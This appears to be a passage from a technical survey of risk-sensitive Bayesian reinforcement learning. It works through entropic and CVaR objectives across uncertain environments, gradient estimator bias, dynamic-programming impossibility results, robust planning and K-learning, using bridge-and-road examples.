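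The method is only approximate in general, because its policy depends on the current state and treats the belief as fixed. In this example, an adaptive agent could learn from the payment for the rope whether the bridge was out, then take the road in B and earn 12 instead of 7. *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2019) also applies a risk measure across environments, but looks for policies that can use the whole history.

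Each sweep takes time proportional to the number of environments. If the belief covers infinitely many, the agent must use a random sample. Dimitrakakis derived a sample size that guarantees a given accuracy for the risk-neutral method. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, returns can reach 20, and guaranteeing an expected error of at most 1 requires 216,000 environments. He called such numbers computationally prohibitive and used between 1 and 16. On Chain, a standard exploration task, the total reward over 1,000 steps was 3,166 with one sampled environment, 3,358 with eight and 3,376 with sixteen. Planning in the average environment earned 3,287.

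Small samples are probably riskier for a cautious agent, whose choices can depend on rare, bad environments. If such an environment has a probability of 0.05, a sample of sixteen environments omits it 44% of the time, and the agent then plans as if it did not exist.

### A gradient that reweights environments

For the policy gradient, let θ be the parameters of the policy and E_μ its expected return in environment μ. The objective is

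J(θ) = (1/β) log Σ ξ(μ) exp(βE_μ)

Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum in the denominator. Differentiating each exponential brings down a factor of β, which cancels the 1/β in front:

∇J = Σ w(μ) ∇E_μ, where w(μ) = ξ(μ) exp(βE_μ) / Σ ξ(μ′) exp(βE_μ′)

Each ∇E_μ is the ordinary policy gradient, the direction that raises the average return in that environment. Risk sensitivity affects the update only through the weights. A negative β makes the agent cautious by giving more weight to environments where the current policy does badly, so the agent learns mostly from those, while a positive β makes it learn mostly from environments where the policy already does well. For negative β, the weights equal the pessimistic belief that an opponent would choose in Bäuerle and Rieder's identity.

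Suppose a policy crosses the unknown bridge with probability p and otherwise takes the road. Its expected return is 5 + 5p in A and 5 − 5p in B, so the gradient is 5(w(A) − w(B)). At β = −0.1, the weights on A and B are 0.6 and 0.4 for the policy that never crosses. The gradient is then 1, so the agent starts to cross more often. For the policy that always crosses, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64 and the gradient is −1.4. The weights are equal, and the gradient is zero, at p = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

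At that point the objective is 5.20, compared with 5 for always taking the road and 4.77 for always crossing. Backward induction would take the road, because it picks one action per state. The two algorithms can therefore reach different policies for the same objective and belief. Randomising scores higher because the environment objective ignores chance within an environment. If an episode has many trips, the mixture limits the loss in B. On a single trip, the agent still gets 10, 5 or 0, and the advantage exists only in the objective.

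### Estimating the gradient from simulations

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use a small neural network with one hidden layer to set the probability of each action. The agent samples environments from its belief, simulates episodes (rollouts) in them and updates the network. It then follows the new policy for one real episode and revises its belief afterward, so nothing it learns during an episode can affect its policy until the next one.

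The algorithm estimates ∇E_μ by multiplying a rollout's return by the direction that would make the rollout's actions more likely. For each term in the sum, it draws two environments. In the first, it runs two separate sets of rollouts, one for the weight exp(βE_μ) and one for ∇E_μ. It uses the second only for the denominator.

The separation matters because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. If one rollout supplied both the weight and the gradient, a return that was high by chance would distort both. The same applies to the numerator and denominator, which is why the preprint calls for independent samples "to avoid bias". Some bias remains, because the average of 1/D is larger than 1 divided by the average of D. But when D is independent of the numerator, this error only multiplies the average gradient by a factor greater than 1, which makes the steps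 too long on average without changing their average direction.

A more serious bias comes from the exponential. The agent does not know E_μ and has to use the average return of M rollouts. For a negative or positive β, the exponential is convex, so noise in that average raises the expected weight. If the returns in an environment are roughly normal with variance σ², the weight is too large by a factor of about

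exp(β²σ²/(2M))

Environments with noisier returns therefore get too much weight. For the random bridge at β = −0.1, the excess weight is 13% with one rollout and 1.2% with ten. With one rollout, each environment gets the weight it would have under the return objective, but the gradient within the environment is still risk-neutral. An algorithm meant to respond only to epistemic uncertainty then responds partly to aleatory uncertainty.

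Sampling more environments does not remove this bias. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, studied estimates that apply a nonlinear function to a sampled average. With N outer samples (here, environments) and M inner samples for each (rollouts), the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N + 1/M² if the function is smooth, so both N and M have to grow for the error to approach zero. The problem is easier when the belief covers only a few environments, because the agent can pool many rollouts for each one and the error falls at the usual Monte Carlo rate.

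With N = 100 and M = 10, a single update needs 200 sampled environments and 3,000 rollouts. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis name the algorithm's speed as a main obstacle, since representing the uncertainty well takes many environments and theirs were slow to sample. Both versions of the paper print the update with a minus sign, although maximising the objective requires a plus.

### CVaR across environments

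The preprint also considers an agent that maximises CVaR over environments. For a given policy, the value at risk q is the smallest z for which

ξ(E_μ ≤ z) ≥ α

The epistemic CVaR is the average of E_μ over the worst fraction α of the belief:

CVaR = [ Σ ξ(μ)E_μ + (α − ξ(E_μ < q)) q ] / α

The sum covers the environments with E_μ below q, and the second term adds enough probability at q to bring the total to α. The mixed bridge has expected returns of 9 in A and 1.5 in B. At α = 0.5, the worst half consists of B's entire probability of 0.4 and 0.1 from A, so the epistemic CVaR is (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 9)/0.5 = 3. This is higher than the overall CVaR of 2 because it leaves out the chance of failure within each environment.

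The first inequality in the printed definition is reversed. The definition takes the smallest z such that E_μ is *at least* z with probability α or more, but every sufficiently low z meets that condition, so there is no smallest one. The final formula also lacks the division by α. The preprint describes the goal as doing well in the environments that are least likely under the belief, but CVaR concerns those where the policy does worst. For example, B would still be the bad case for the bridge if it had a probability of 0.9.

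*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) derives the gradient of the same kind of objective for an agent that faces a new task each time. The gradient is the average of ∇E_μ over only the worst tasks. The agent runs several rollouts per task, ranks the tasks by average return and learns only from the lowest fraction α. It uses every rollout from those tasks, including the successful ones, because it ranks tasks rather than individual episodes.

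This gradient allows a wider choice of baselines than the gradient for the CVaR of individual returns. Policy gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, such as a learned estimate of the state's value, to reduce noise. For the CVaR of returns, any baseline other than the value at risk biases the gradient, because changing the policy changes how likely the bad episodes are. Greenberg and colleagues proved that any baseline independent of the policy's parameters does not bias the task-level gradient, since the policy has no effect on how likely each task is.

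The drawback is that the agent wastes most of its data, discarding 95% of its rollouts at α = 0.05. In simulated control problems, this simple version failed to learn. A second version that deliberately sampled harder tasks learned and consistently improved results on the worst tasks, but it requires a simulator in which the designer can choose the task.

### When the caution fades

A small negative β subtracts roughly (|β|/2)Var(E_μ) from the average return, and this penalty shrinks to zero as the agent's belief concentrates on one environment. For example, suppose crossing a bridge returns 10 with an unknown probability, and the agent initially treats every probability as equally likely. At β = −0.1, the penalty is about 0.42 before the first crossing, 0.09 after six successes in ten crossings and 0.001 after 600 in a thousand.

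Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, measured this effect on Frozen Lake, a small navigation problem. They gave each method a fixed set of 5 or 50 observations and repeated the test with 50 independent datasets. The table shows the average cost in the true environment. Lower is better, and the best possible cost is 32.50.

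| Objective | 5 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting environment | 37.06 | 33.34 |
| Mean over the belief | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| CVaR, worst half of the belief | 33.10 | 32.76 |
| CVaR, worst tenth of the belief | 32.85 | 32.74 |

The gap between the mean and the most cautious objective fell from 1.03 to 0.04. Caution also lowered the average cost here, so the test does not show how much caution hurts performance when the two conflict. Wang and colleagues proved that the risk-adjusted cost of every policy converges to its true cost as the data grows, under conditions that include having data from every part of the problem. An agent that chooses its own actions may never collect such data. If it always takes the safe road, its belief about the bridge stays at 0.6 and it remains just as cautious.

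The agent also stays cautious when the environment changes between episodes. Suppose each episode starts with a new draw that puts the agent in A with probability 0.6 and in B with probability 0.4, without telling it which. After a thousand episodes, the agent may know these probabilities exactly, but it still starts each episode without knowing which environment it is in. Var(E_μ) for the unknown bridge is therefore still 24 at the start of each episode, so the agent still has the same reason to be cautious.

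These draws average out over many episodes, but Greenberg and colleagues describe a case where individual draws matter. If each client of a product is a separate task and 10% of clients get poor results, a high average does not help those clients, and their complaints may deter others.

### The 2019 experiments

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis first tested the backward induction on a grid with a goal and some water. Each ordinary step gave a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal ended the episode with a reward of 0, and falling into the water ended it with a reward of −10. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, with γ = 0.99. A second environment was nearly identical but had its goal elsewhere, so the agent was uncertain about the goal's location.

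Average regret over about 100 runs rose as the agent became more risk-seeking. The risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, apart from a minor difference in the number of falls. The rewards may explain this, since wandering for the full 100 steps gives a discounted return of about −6.3, while an immediate fall gives −10. Even a risk-neutral agent therefore has good reason to avoid the water. Regret is also a poor test of caution, because it compares average returns with those of the best risk-neutral policy. The result supports the claim that a positive β produces more exploration than this task needs, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a negative β.

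The second test used the policy gradient on a stopping problem. An investor could take an option at its current value or pay 0.1 to wait, for up to 20 steps. At each step the value was multiplied by 2 or 0.5, and then by 0.95. The chance of a rise was 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85, depending on the environment. The agent represented its belief about the unknown rewards and transitions with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions.

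The researchers described the agent with β = −0.001 and the one with the CVaR objective as "overly cautious". The agents with β = −0.01 and β = −0.1 behaved much like risk-neutral ones. In theory the order should be reversed, because of the three β values, −0.001 should produce the agent closest to risk-neutral. The preprint does not explain this result.

Noise or incomplete training seems more likely than a real effect of β. The risk-neutral reference agent had millions of episodes of data, while the others had hundreds of thousands. The problem may also be a weak test of epistemic caution. With the printed parameters, waiting one step raises the option's expected value by 12%, 40% or 69% in the three environments, so waiting is mostly the better choice in all three. A policy that is best in every environment is optimal for every β. However, the appendix lists a constant, K = 5, without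 explaining its role, so this calculation may omit part of the problem.

### The 2020 experiments

The conference version replaced the grid with Chain and added a multi-task form of each problem. In Chain, the agent moves along a line of states towards a large reward at the far end and sometimes falls back to the start. The single-task form uses the same environment throughout, while the multi-task form draws one at random for each episode. The agent may have seen that environment before but cannot identify it at first.

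Eriksson and Dimitrakakis compared their agents with risk-neutral agents and with an agent that was cautious only about aleatory risk. They measured each agent's average return, its utility across environments and the CVaR of its returns.

| Test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Chain, single task | All methods found the same best behaviour |
| Chain, multi-task | Only the epistemic method found a good risk-averse policy |
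| Stopping, single task | The epistemic agent performed like the risk-neutral one, while the aleatory agent behaved differently |
| Stopping, multi-task | The researchers expected more caution from the risk-averse agents |

The first three results fit the theory. Epistemic caution made little difference in a fixed environment that the agent could learn, but it mattered in Chain when the environment kept changing. For the multi-task stopping problem, the text gives the expected result but does not describe the actual one.

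The multi-task Chain result is the best evidence for the framework in either paper, but it comes from one small test problem. The results appear only in a figure, and the text does not give the value of β or the number of runs, so a reader cannot tell how large or reliable the advantage was. The epistemic agent also maximises one of the three scores, which gives it an advantage on that score. Its good CVaR is more informative, because CVaR was not its objective. Eriksson restates both algorithms in his 2022 thesis and refers readers to the conference paper for results.

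In *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020) used a related method that maximises the average return while requiring the entropic value across environments to stay above a threshold. On a pole-balancing task with deterministic but unknown dynamics, their agent's average return was close to that of a risk-neutral agent, with less than half the variance. An agent that was cautious only about aleatory risk had as much variance as the risk-neutral one, as expected, since the task had no randomness to avoid.

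That comparison isolates epistemic caution better than the stopping problem does, but the printed formula gives the constraint the wrong sign, so a positive penalty makes the agent learn less from bad environments instead of more. If the code followed the formula and kept the penalty positive, as the paper specifies, something other than the intended caution must have reduced the variance.

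## Which risk measures allow dynamic programming over uncertain environments

The 2019 backward induction stores a table of values for every candidate environment. A planner would save a lot of computation if it could store one risk-adjusted value per state and update it with a Bellman equation, as it can in a known environment. Benyamine and colleagues identified which risk measures allow this and found that almost none do.

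### Fixed and redrawn environments

In their framework, the agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and it maximises ρ(E[R | μ, π]), where ρ is a risk measure over environments. The Bellman equation they test applies ρ to one step at a time:

V(s) = max over a of ρ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

Here P is random because the agent is unsure of it. Whether the equation gives the right answer depends on how long each draw of P lasts. A fixed environment keeps the same transition probabilities throughout, while a redrawn environment draws new ones independently at every step. The unknown bridge belongs to a fixed environment, since the agent could learn nothing from earlier crossings if the environment were redrawn before each one.

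A two-state example shows the difference. In the first state the agent receives 1 per step. It stays there with probability X and otherwise moves to a final state that pays nothing. The agent has no choices to make, γ is 1/2, and the belief treats every X between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If X is fixed, the expected return is

1 + X/2 + X²/4 + … = 1/(1 − X/2)

and its average over X is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. A Bellman update instead uses the average chance of staying, which is 1/2, and gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 = 1.347.

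The update is too low because staying is evidence that X is high. After one stay, the expected value of X rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected remaining return rises from 1.386 to 1.545. Using 1.545 in the update gives the correct value, 1 + ¼ × 1.545 = 1.386. So even a risk-neutral agent needs a value for each pair of state and belief. In a redrawn environment, staying gives no information about the next X, and the true value is 4/3, which satisfies the equation.

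### The theorem

Benyamine and colleagues consider non-constant risk measures that are monotone and depend only on the distribution of returns. They ask for which of these the Bellman equation holds in every finite, discounted problem where the transition probabilities out of different states are independent under the belief and the set of possible transition probabilities is convex. A belief with separate Dirichlet counts for each state and action meets both conditions.

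In a fixed environment, the equation holds for every problem only if ρ is the worst case or the best case. In a redrawn environment, it also holds if ρ is the mean. Both results apply to evaluating a given policy and to finding the best one. For any other measure, the equation fails for at least one problem, though it may still hold in particular cases.

The proof needs only a small branching problem. The agent goes left with probability Z and right otherwise. Its expected return is X on the left and Y on the right, and all three quantities are uncertain and independent. A Bellman equation replaces X and Y with their risk-adjusted values, so it requires

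ρ( γ[ZX + (1 − Z)Y] ) = ρ( γ[Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)] )

It follows that ρ(c) = c for any constant c. Setting Z = 1 then gives ρ(γX) = γρ(X), so ρ must scale in proportion to the outcomes. Setting Z = 1/2 gives ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so ρ must be additive for independent gambles.

Scaling rules out entropic risk, because shrinking the returns has the same effect as moving β towards zero. Entropic risk does have an exact recursion in a known, undiscounted environment, but there the utility applies to the return of each possible future. Here, it applies to an average over futures, so a state that the agent reaches with probability p contributes only p times its expected return.

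CVaR does not meet the additivity requirement. If X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the worst half of each averages 0.25, but the worst half of their sum averages 0.67 rather than 0.5.

The theorem of Mu and colleagues implies that a monotone, additive measure must be a weighted average of entropic values. Multiplying the returns by c moves the weight at each β to cβ, so a measure that scales with the returns can have weight only at β = −∞, 0 and +∞, which are the worst case, the mean and the best case. Mixtures of these three fail a last requirement, that ρ(ZX) = ρ(Z)ρ(X) for independent, non-negative Z and X. For example, half the mean plus half the worst case gives 0.25 for each of two independent variables uniform on [0, 1], so their product should give 0.0625, but it gives 0.125. The two-state example then rules out the mean in fixed environments.

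A second version of the theorem replaces monotonicity with continuity, which requires that small changes in the quantiles of the return change ρ only slightly. The worst case is not continuous in this sense, because a tiny probability of a terrible environment can change it a lot. Under this version, the mean is the only measure that allows dynamic programming in redrawn environments, and no measure allows it in fixed ones.

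| Measure across environments | Fixed environment | Redrawn environment |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case or best case | equation holds, fast to solve | equation holds, fast to solve |
| Mean | equation fails, NP-hard | equation holds, fast to solve |
| Value at risk | equation fails, NP-hard | equation fails, NP-hard |
| CVaR or entropic risk | equation fails, difficulty unknown | equation fails, difficulty unknown |

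Finding the policy with the highest mean return is NP-hard, even with only two equally likely environments. This means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that most researchers expect to have none.

### Robust and optimistic planning

Robust planning uses the worst case. Its Bellman equation has an opponent who chooses the transition probabilities in each state:

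V(s) = max over a of min over P of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The best policy may have to randomise, in which case the maximum is taken over probability distributions over actions. The solution is the same whether the environment is fixed or redrawn. Optimistic planning replaces the minimum with a maximum and is just as easy to solve.

The drawback is that both methods ignore the probabilities in the belief and use only the set of possible environments. Under a Dirichlet belief, every transition probability is possible, so a robust planner for the corridor robot would have to assume that "forward" always makes the robot slip back, however often it had worked. Designers therefore restrict the opponent to a plausible set, often a statistical confidence region. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such sets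 are often very large and make the agent too cautious.

The independence condition can make a planner even more cautious. Suppose a courier visits two depots and knows that exactly one of them will pay 5, so the worst possible total is 5. If the planner's opponent chooses separately at each depot, the planner assumes that neither will pay and values the round at 0.

### What the 2019 backward induction solves

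Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's algorithm keeps a table for each environment, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. It can evaluate a given policy correctly. In the two-state example, the table for each X would contain 1/(1 − X/2), and the average would be the correct 1.386. However, the algorithm makes two separate errors when it chooses actions.

One flaw is that the algorithm weights the environments by the same belief in every state. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, identify this flaw in a risk-neutral algorithm of the same design. Suppose the road to the river has a gate that is open with probability 0.1 in environment A and 0.9 in B. With the original weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the unknown bridge appears to be worth 6 and the safe road 5. But an agent that has reached the river is probably in B, since the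 probability of A is now only 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. The bridge is therefore worth only about 1.4.

Su and Petrik correct the weights by using the joint probability of the environment and the state, here 0.06 and 0.36. These probabilities depend on the policy, so their algorithm alternates between computing the weights for the current policy and improving the policy with those weights. The average return never falls between rounds. The algorithm stops when changing the action in any single state would not improve the policy, though this policy may not be the best overall.

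They compared the two kinds of weights on five tasks. On a small pest-control problem, the corrected weights raised the average return from −1,915 to −1,067, while an agent that knew the true environment would have scored −882. The corrected weights also helped on a larger version of that problem, but made almost no difference in river navigation, inventory management or HIV treatment. How much the error matters seems to depend heavily on the task.

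The other error appears only with a curved utility function. At each state, the algorithm applies U to the return still to come, but the stated objective applies U once, to the expected return of the whole episode. The goods example from the previous section is enough to show the gap. Letters pay 3 in either environment, while rope pays 7 in B and nothing in A. With β = −0.1 instead of −0.05, the four fixed plans have these values:

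| Plan | Expected return in A | Expected return in B | Value under the environment objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, then road | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Letters, then bridge | 13 | 3 | 7.77 |
| Rope, then road | 5 | 12 | 7.25 |
| Rope, then bridge | 10 | 7 | 8.69 |

The best plan is to carry rope and cross the bridge. Backward induction starts at the river, where it chooses the road because the road is worth 5 and the bridge alone is worth 4.77. It then chooses letters, because letters followed by the road are worth 8.00 and rope followed by the road is worth only 7.25. It misses the better plan because it evaluates the bridge without accounting for the rope, which would have covered the loss if the bridge failed.

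Correcting one choice at a time would not help either, since changing only the goods or only the route makes the 8.00 plan worse. The policy gradient does better here. If the agent carries rope with probability p and crosses the bridge with probability q, its expected return is 8 − 3p + 5q in A and 8 + 4p − 5q in B. Starting from letters and the road, the gradient first raises q, then raises p once q is high enough for rope to be a useful hedge. The objective has no suboptimal local maxima in this example, so gradient ascent with small enough steps leads to the 8.69 plan.

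Problems with more steps can have local optima that are not global, because the chance of reaching a state depends on earlier choices. Policy gradients find the best policy in ordinary tabular problems, but Su and Petrik warn against expecting the same with several candidate environments. In their tests, two gradient methods did no better than the uncorrected weights on any of the five tasks.

### Adding the belief to the state

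The belief as part of the state repairs the two-state example. It also gives an exact recursion for exponential utility of the return. With known rewards and no discounting,

W(s, ξ) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a, ξ) exp(βW(s′, ξ′)) }

Dynamic programming over pairs of state and belief works here because the return objective averages exp(βR) over both environments and random transitions. The planner can group the terms by next state, and within each group the weights on the environments are the updated belief ξ′. However, the number of pairs grows rapidly. For CVaR of the return, the planner must also track the running total of rewards, as in known environments. Tracking this total avoids the flaw that Hau and colleagues found in tracking a risk level.

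The same step does not rescue the environment objective. There, the average over next states is inside the exponential:

exp(β Σ P(s′ | μ) E[R | μ, s′])

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the contributions of different next states multiply and the planner cannot optimise them separately. The best action in one state depends on what the agent would have done in another.

Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rivers. The north river has the unknown bridge, which returns 10 in A and 0 in B, and the south river has a ferry, which returns 0 in A and 12 in B. Each river also has a road that returns 5. At β = −0.1, the bridge has a value of 4.77 and the ferry 3.28, so an agent that chooses after the toss takes the road at either river. Before the toss, a plan to take the bridge at the north river and the ferry at the south river has an expected return of 5 in A and 6 in B. Its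 value is 5.39, which is higher than the road's 5.

The coin reveals nothing about the environment, so the belief is the same before and after the toss. A policy that depends only on the river and the belief must therefore prescribe the same behaviour whether the agent is carrying out the plan or facing the river as a separate problem. It is also debatable whether the agent should want this hedge, which, like the randomised policy in the previous section, limits real losses only over many trips.

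Bäuerle and Rieder's pessimistic belief allows dynamic programming indirectly. The planner can solve an ordinary Bayes-adaptive problem for any given starting belief, but it has to solve the whole problem again for each candidate until it finds the pessimistic one. The best policy may also have to randomise.

### Nested measures

A designer can also keep the one-step equation and accept the new objective it defines, which applies nested risk to the transition probabilities. In the two-state example, the worst half of the values of X average 0.25, so nested CVaR at α = 0.5 solves v = 1 + ½ × 0.25 × v, which gives 1.143, compared with 1.151 for CVaR of the expected return in a fixed environment.

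The numbers are close here, but the nested objective is computed as if the agent's uncertainty about the environment reset at every step. Lobo and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing doses of chemotherapy. The patient's present condition is evidence of how that patient responds to the drug, but a planner can use this evidence only if the response stays the same over time. The theorem does not apply to nested measures because they depend on more than the final distribution, as the example of the bridge with two gates showed.

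### Percentile and soft-robust objectives

Percentile optimisation maximises the value at risk of the expected return across environments. The agent looks for the highest y that its policy can reach with a chosen level of confidence:

max over π and y of { y }, subject to ξ(E[R | μ, π] ≥ y) ≥ 1 − α

The result is easy to explain to a user, for instance as "an average return of at least 5 with 90% confidence". But like any value at risk, it does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the chosen percentile are. At α = 0.5, the unknown bridge would score 10 even if a failure gave a return of −1,000,000.

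Lobo and colleagues study an alternative, the soft-robust objective:

w × mean + (1 − w) × CVaR

Both terms are taken across environments, and w is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the unknown bridge has a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 2, so its score is 2 + 4w and the agent crosses only if w is above 0.75. The score is also the lowest mean an opponent can produce by reweighting the environments, if the opponent can multiply each probability by a factor between w and w + (1 − w)/α. At w = 0.5, the opponent can lower the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.4, which makes the bridge worth 4.

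The soft-robust problem is NP-hard because it includes optimising the mean, which is NP-hard, as a special case. This does not show how hard it is to optimise CVaR alone at a fixed level below 1, so the table lists that difficulty as unknown.

The fixed-environment problem is harder, but solving it can keep a planner from overestimating its policy's return. A planner that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Lobo and colleagues proved that, when the objective is the mean and the true environment is drawn from the prior, the average return of the optimal policy for the fixed-environment problem equals the planner's prediction. In a test with five states, three actions and 100 observations, planning with the observed frequencies consistently overestimated the return. Planning in the average environment reduced the error slightly, and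 the fixed-environment method eliminated it.

One way to compute a soft-robust policy is to solve a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This finds the best deterministic policy but is practical only for small problems. Another way is to replace the objective with a robust planning problem, which scales to continuous states but gives only an approximate answer.

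## Risk-seeking utilities as a way to explore

A positive β makes an agent value an option more when it is unsure what the option returns. This can help even a designer who cares only about the average return, because the agent then tries options it would otherwise never learn about.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of only 0.4 to environment A, where the unknown bridge returns 10. The bridge's mean return is then 4, while the road still returns 5. An agent that compares means and does not plan to learn takes the road on every trip, so its belief never changes. At β = 0.1, the bridge's entropic value across environments is 5.23, so the agent crosses, and one crossing reveals the environment. The agent then keeps crossing in A but goes back to the road in B, because uncertainty no longer adds to the bridge's value.

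Over 100 trips, the first agent earns 500. The risk-seeking agent earns 1,000 with probability 0.4 and 495 otherwise, or 697 on average. A Bayes-optimal agent would also cross, but it would have to plan over its future beliefs to reach that decision. Risk-seeking requires less computation, but it is an imperfect substitute because at β = 0.1 the risk-seeking agent would cross even on its last trip, when it can no longer use what it learns.

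When the agent learns more gradually, the bonus also shrinks more gradually. If the agent's belief about an action's mean return is normal with mean m and variance v, the entropic value is m + βv/2, where βv/2 is the bonus. Let σ² be the variance of a single return, and suppose the prior is worth one observation. After n tries, v = σ²/(n + 1), so the bonus is half its initial size after one try and a tenth after nine.

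### K-learning

O'Donoghue turned this idea into an algorithm, K-learning, and proved a bound on its regret. The paper's risk parameter is a "temperature" τ = 1/β, so the certainty equivalent is τ log E[exp(R/τ)]. The agent becomes risk-neutral as τ goes to infinity (β goes to 0), whereas the paper mistakenly states that this happens as τ goes to 0.

The derivation starts from what regret measures, the gap to an agent that knows its environment. Return to the original belief, with a probability of 0.6 for A. An informed traveller takes the bridge in A and the road in B, and so earns 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 on average. The uninformed agent can expect at most 6 from one trip. K-learning needs an estimate that is never below the informed traveller's 8, and two inequalities supply it. Write X(a) for the unknown value of action a. The mean of the largest X(a) is at most its certainty equivalent,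 by Jensen's inequality, and the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum:

E[max X(a)] ≤ τ log E[max exp(X(a)/τ)] ≤ τ log Σ E[exp(X(a)/τ)]

This holds for every positive τ, so the agent can look for the τ that gives the lowest bound. Here the lowest bound is 9.24, at a τ of about 2.15.

In an episode of L steps, the agent applies the same reasoning backwards from the end. At step l, it adds a bonus to the expected reward of each action:

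bonus = (σ² + (L − l)²) / (2τ(n + 1))

The σ² term accounts for uncertainty about the mean reward, and the (L − l)² term accounts for uncertainty about where the action leads. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of two possible next states can differ by at most L − l, the number of steps left. The (L − l)² term dominates in long episodes. At the first of 30 steps with σ = 1, it contributes 841 of the 842 in the numerator.

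The agent then solves a "soft" Bellman equation:

K(s, a) = E[r(s, a)] + bonus + Σ E[P(s′ | s, a)] τ log Σ exp(K(s′, a′)/τ)

The first sum runs over next states and the second over the actions available there. The ordinary equation uses the largest value among those actions, and the soft version gives a slightly higher value. For example, if two actions each have a value of 5, the soft version gives 5.69 at τ = 1.

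Benyamine and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact Bellman equation for entropic risk over a fixed environment. K-learning does not need one, because its K-values are upper bounds on the entropic values and the regret proof relies only on those bounds.

Finally, the agent follows a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(K(s, a)/τ). This policy maximizes the average K-value plus τ times its entropy, a measure of randomness. The soft maximum is the highest value of this sum. In the bridge example at τ = 2.15, the agent crosses with probability 0.86.

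### The regret bound

After T steps in total, K-learning's Bayesian regret is at most

2√( (σ² + L²) |X| |A| T log|A| (1 + log(T/L)) )

where |A| is the number of actions and |X| is the number of states, counted separately for each step of the episode if necessary. Without the logarithms, this grows like L^(3/2) √(|S||A|T), where |S| is the ordinary number of states. The average regret per step therefore goes to zero.

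No algorithm can guarantee less than the order of √(L|S||A|T) on every problem, so the bound is a factor of L from the best possible. O'Donoghue adds that the two are not strictly comparable, because K-learning's bound relies on extra assumptions:

- The belief about each mean reward narrows at least as fast as a normal distribution would.
- Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The belief about transitions starts as a Dirichlet distribution.
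- The agent never visits a state twice in one episode. Treating each state at each step as a separate state ensures this, at the cost of a factor of √L.

Because the bound is on Bayesian regret, it promises little about an environment that the prior made very unlikely.

### A schedule for ten arms

The simplest test case is a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, called arms, whose mean rewards the agent has to learn. There are no transitions to be unsure about, so the bonus is σ²/(2τ(n + 1)). K-learning sets the temperature in round t to

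τ = √( σ²|A|(1 + log t) / (4t log|A|) )

For ten arms and σ = 1, the schedule gives these values:

| Round | τ | β = 1/τ | Bonus, untried arm | Bonus, arm with a tenth of the tries | Bonus, arm with half of the tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.48 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.1 | 2.03 | 0.20 (9 tries) | 0.04 (49 tries) |
| 1,000 | 0.093 | 10.8 | 5.40 | 0.05 (99 tries) | 0.01 (499 tries) |
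| 10,000 | 0.033 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 0.015 (999 tries) | 0.003 (4,999 tries) |

The agent becomes steadily more risk-seeking as β rises from about 1 to 30, but the bonuses for the arms it uses keep falling. This is because the variance of its belief about those arms shrinks roughly as 1/t, while β grows slightly more slowly than √t.

A high τ makes the agent choose more randomly, which can increase regret by up to τ log|A| per round, while a low τ inflates the bonuses. As data arrive and the variances fall, the agent can use a lower τ. For this bandit, the regret bound is 0.85 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.11 over 100,000. Picking arms at random would give an average regret of 1.54 per round if the means come from a standard normal distribution.

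If τ stayed at 1.04, an agent choosing between two arms whose means differ by 0.2 would pick the worse one 45% of the time, however much data it had. With the schedule's τ for round 10,000, it picks the worse arm about once in 400 choices. A designer who knows the number of episodes in advance can instead fix τ at the schedule's final value and get essentially the same bound. The agent can also recompute the best τ before each episode by solving a convex optimisation problem, which does at least as well in theory.

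This helps explain why average regret rose in the 2019 gridworld as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis made their agent more risk-seeking. They kept β fixed during each run, regardless of how much data the agent had. They also write in their appendix that a second environment ensures "there is always epistemic uncertainty", although in the main text they expect the uncertainty to fall. If the uncertainty did persist, an agent with a fixed positive β would keep giving up reward to explore.

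The two methods also apply the utility to different returns. The environment objective scores a single policy by its returns across all the candidate environments, while K-learning scores an action by the return that would follow if the agent then acted optimally in whichever environment is real. K-learning's guarantee does not imply that risk-seeking beats risk neutrality on every problem. In a small grid there is little to discover, so extra exploration mostly lowers the return. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggested, as future work, an agent that changes β over time.

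### Other ways to reward uncertainty

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the belief and acts for a whole episode as if it were the true one. With the original belief, it crosses the unknown bridge 60% of the time. Thompson sampling for learning in MDPs, known as PSRL, has essentially the same regret bound as K-learning.

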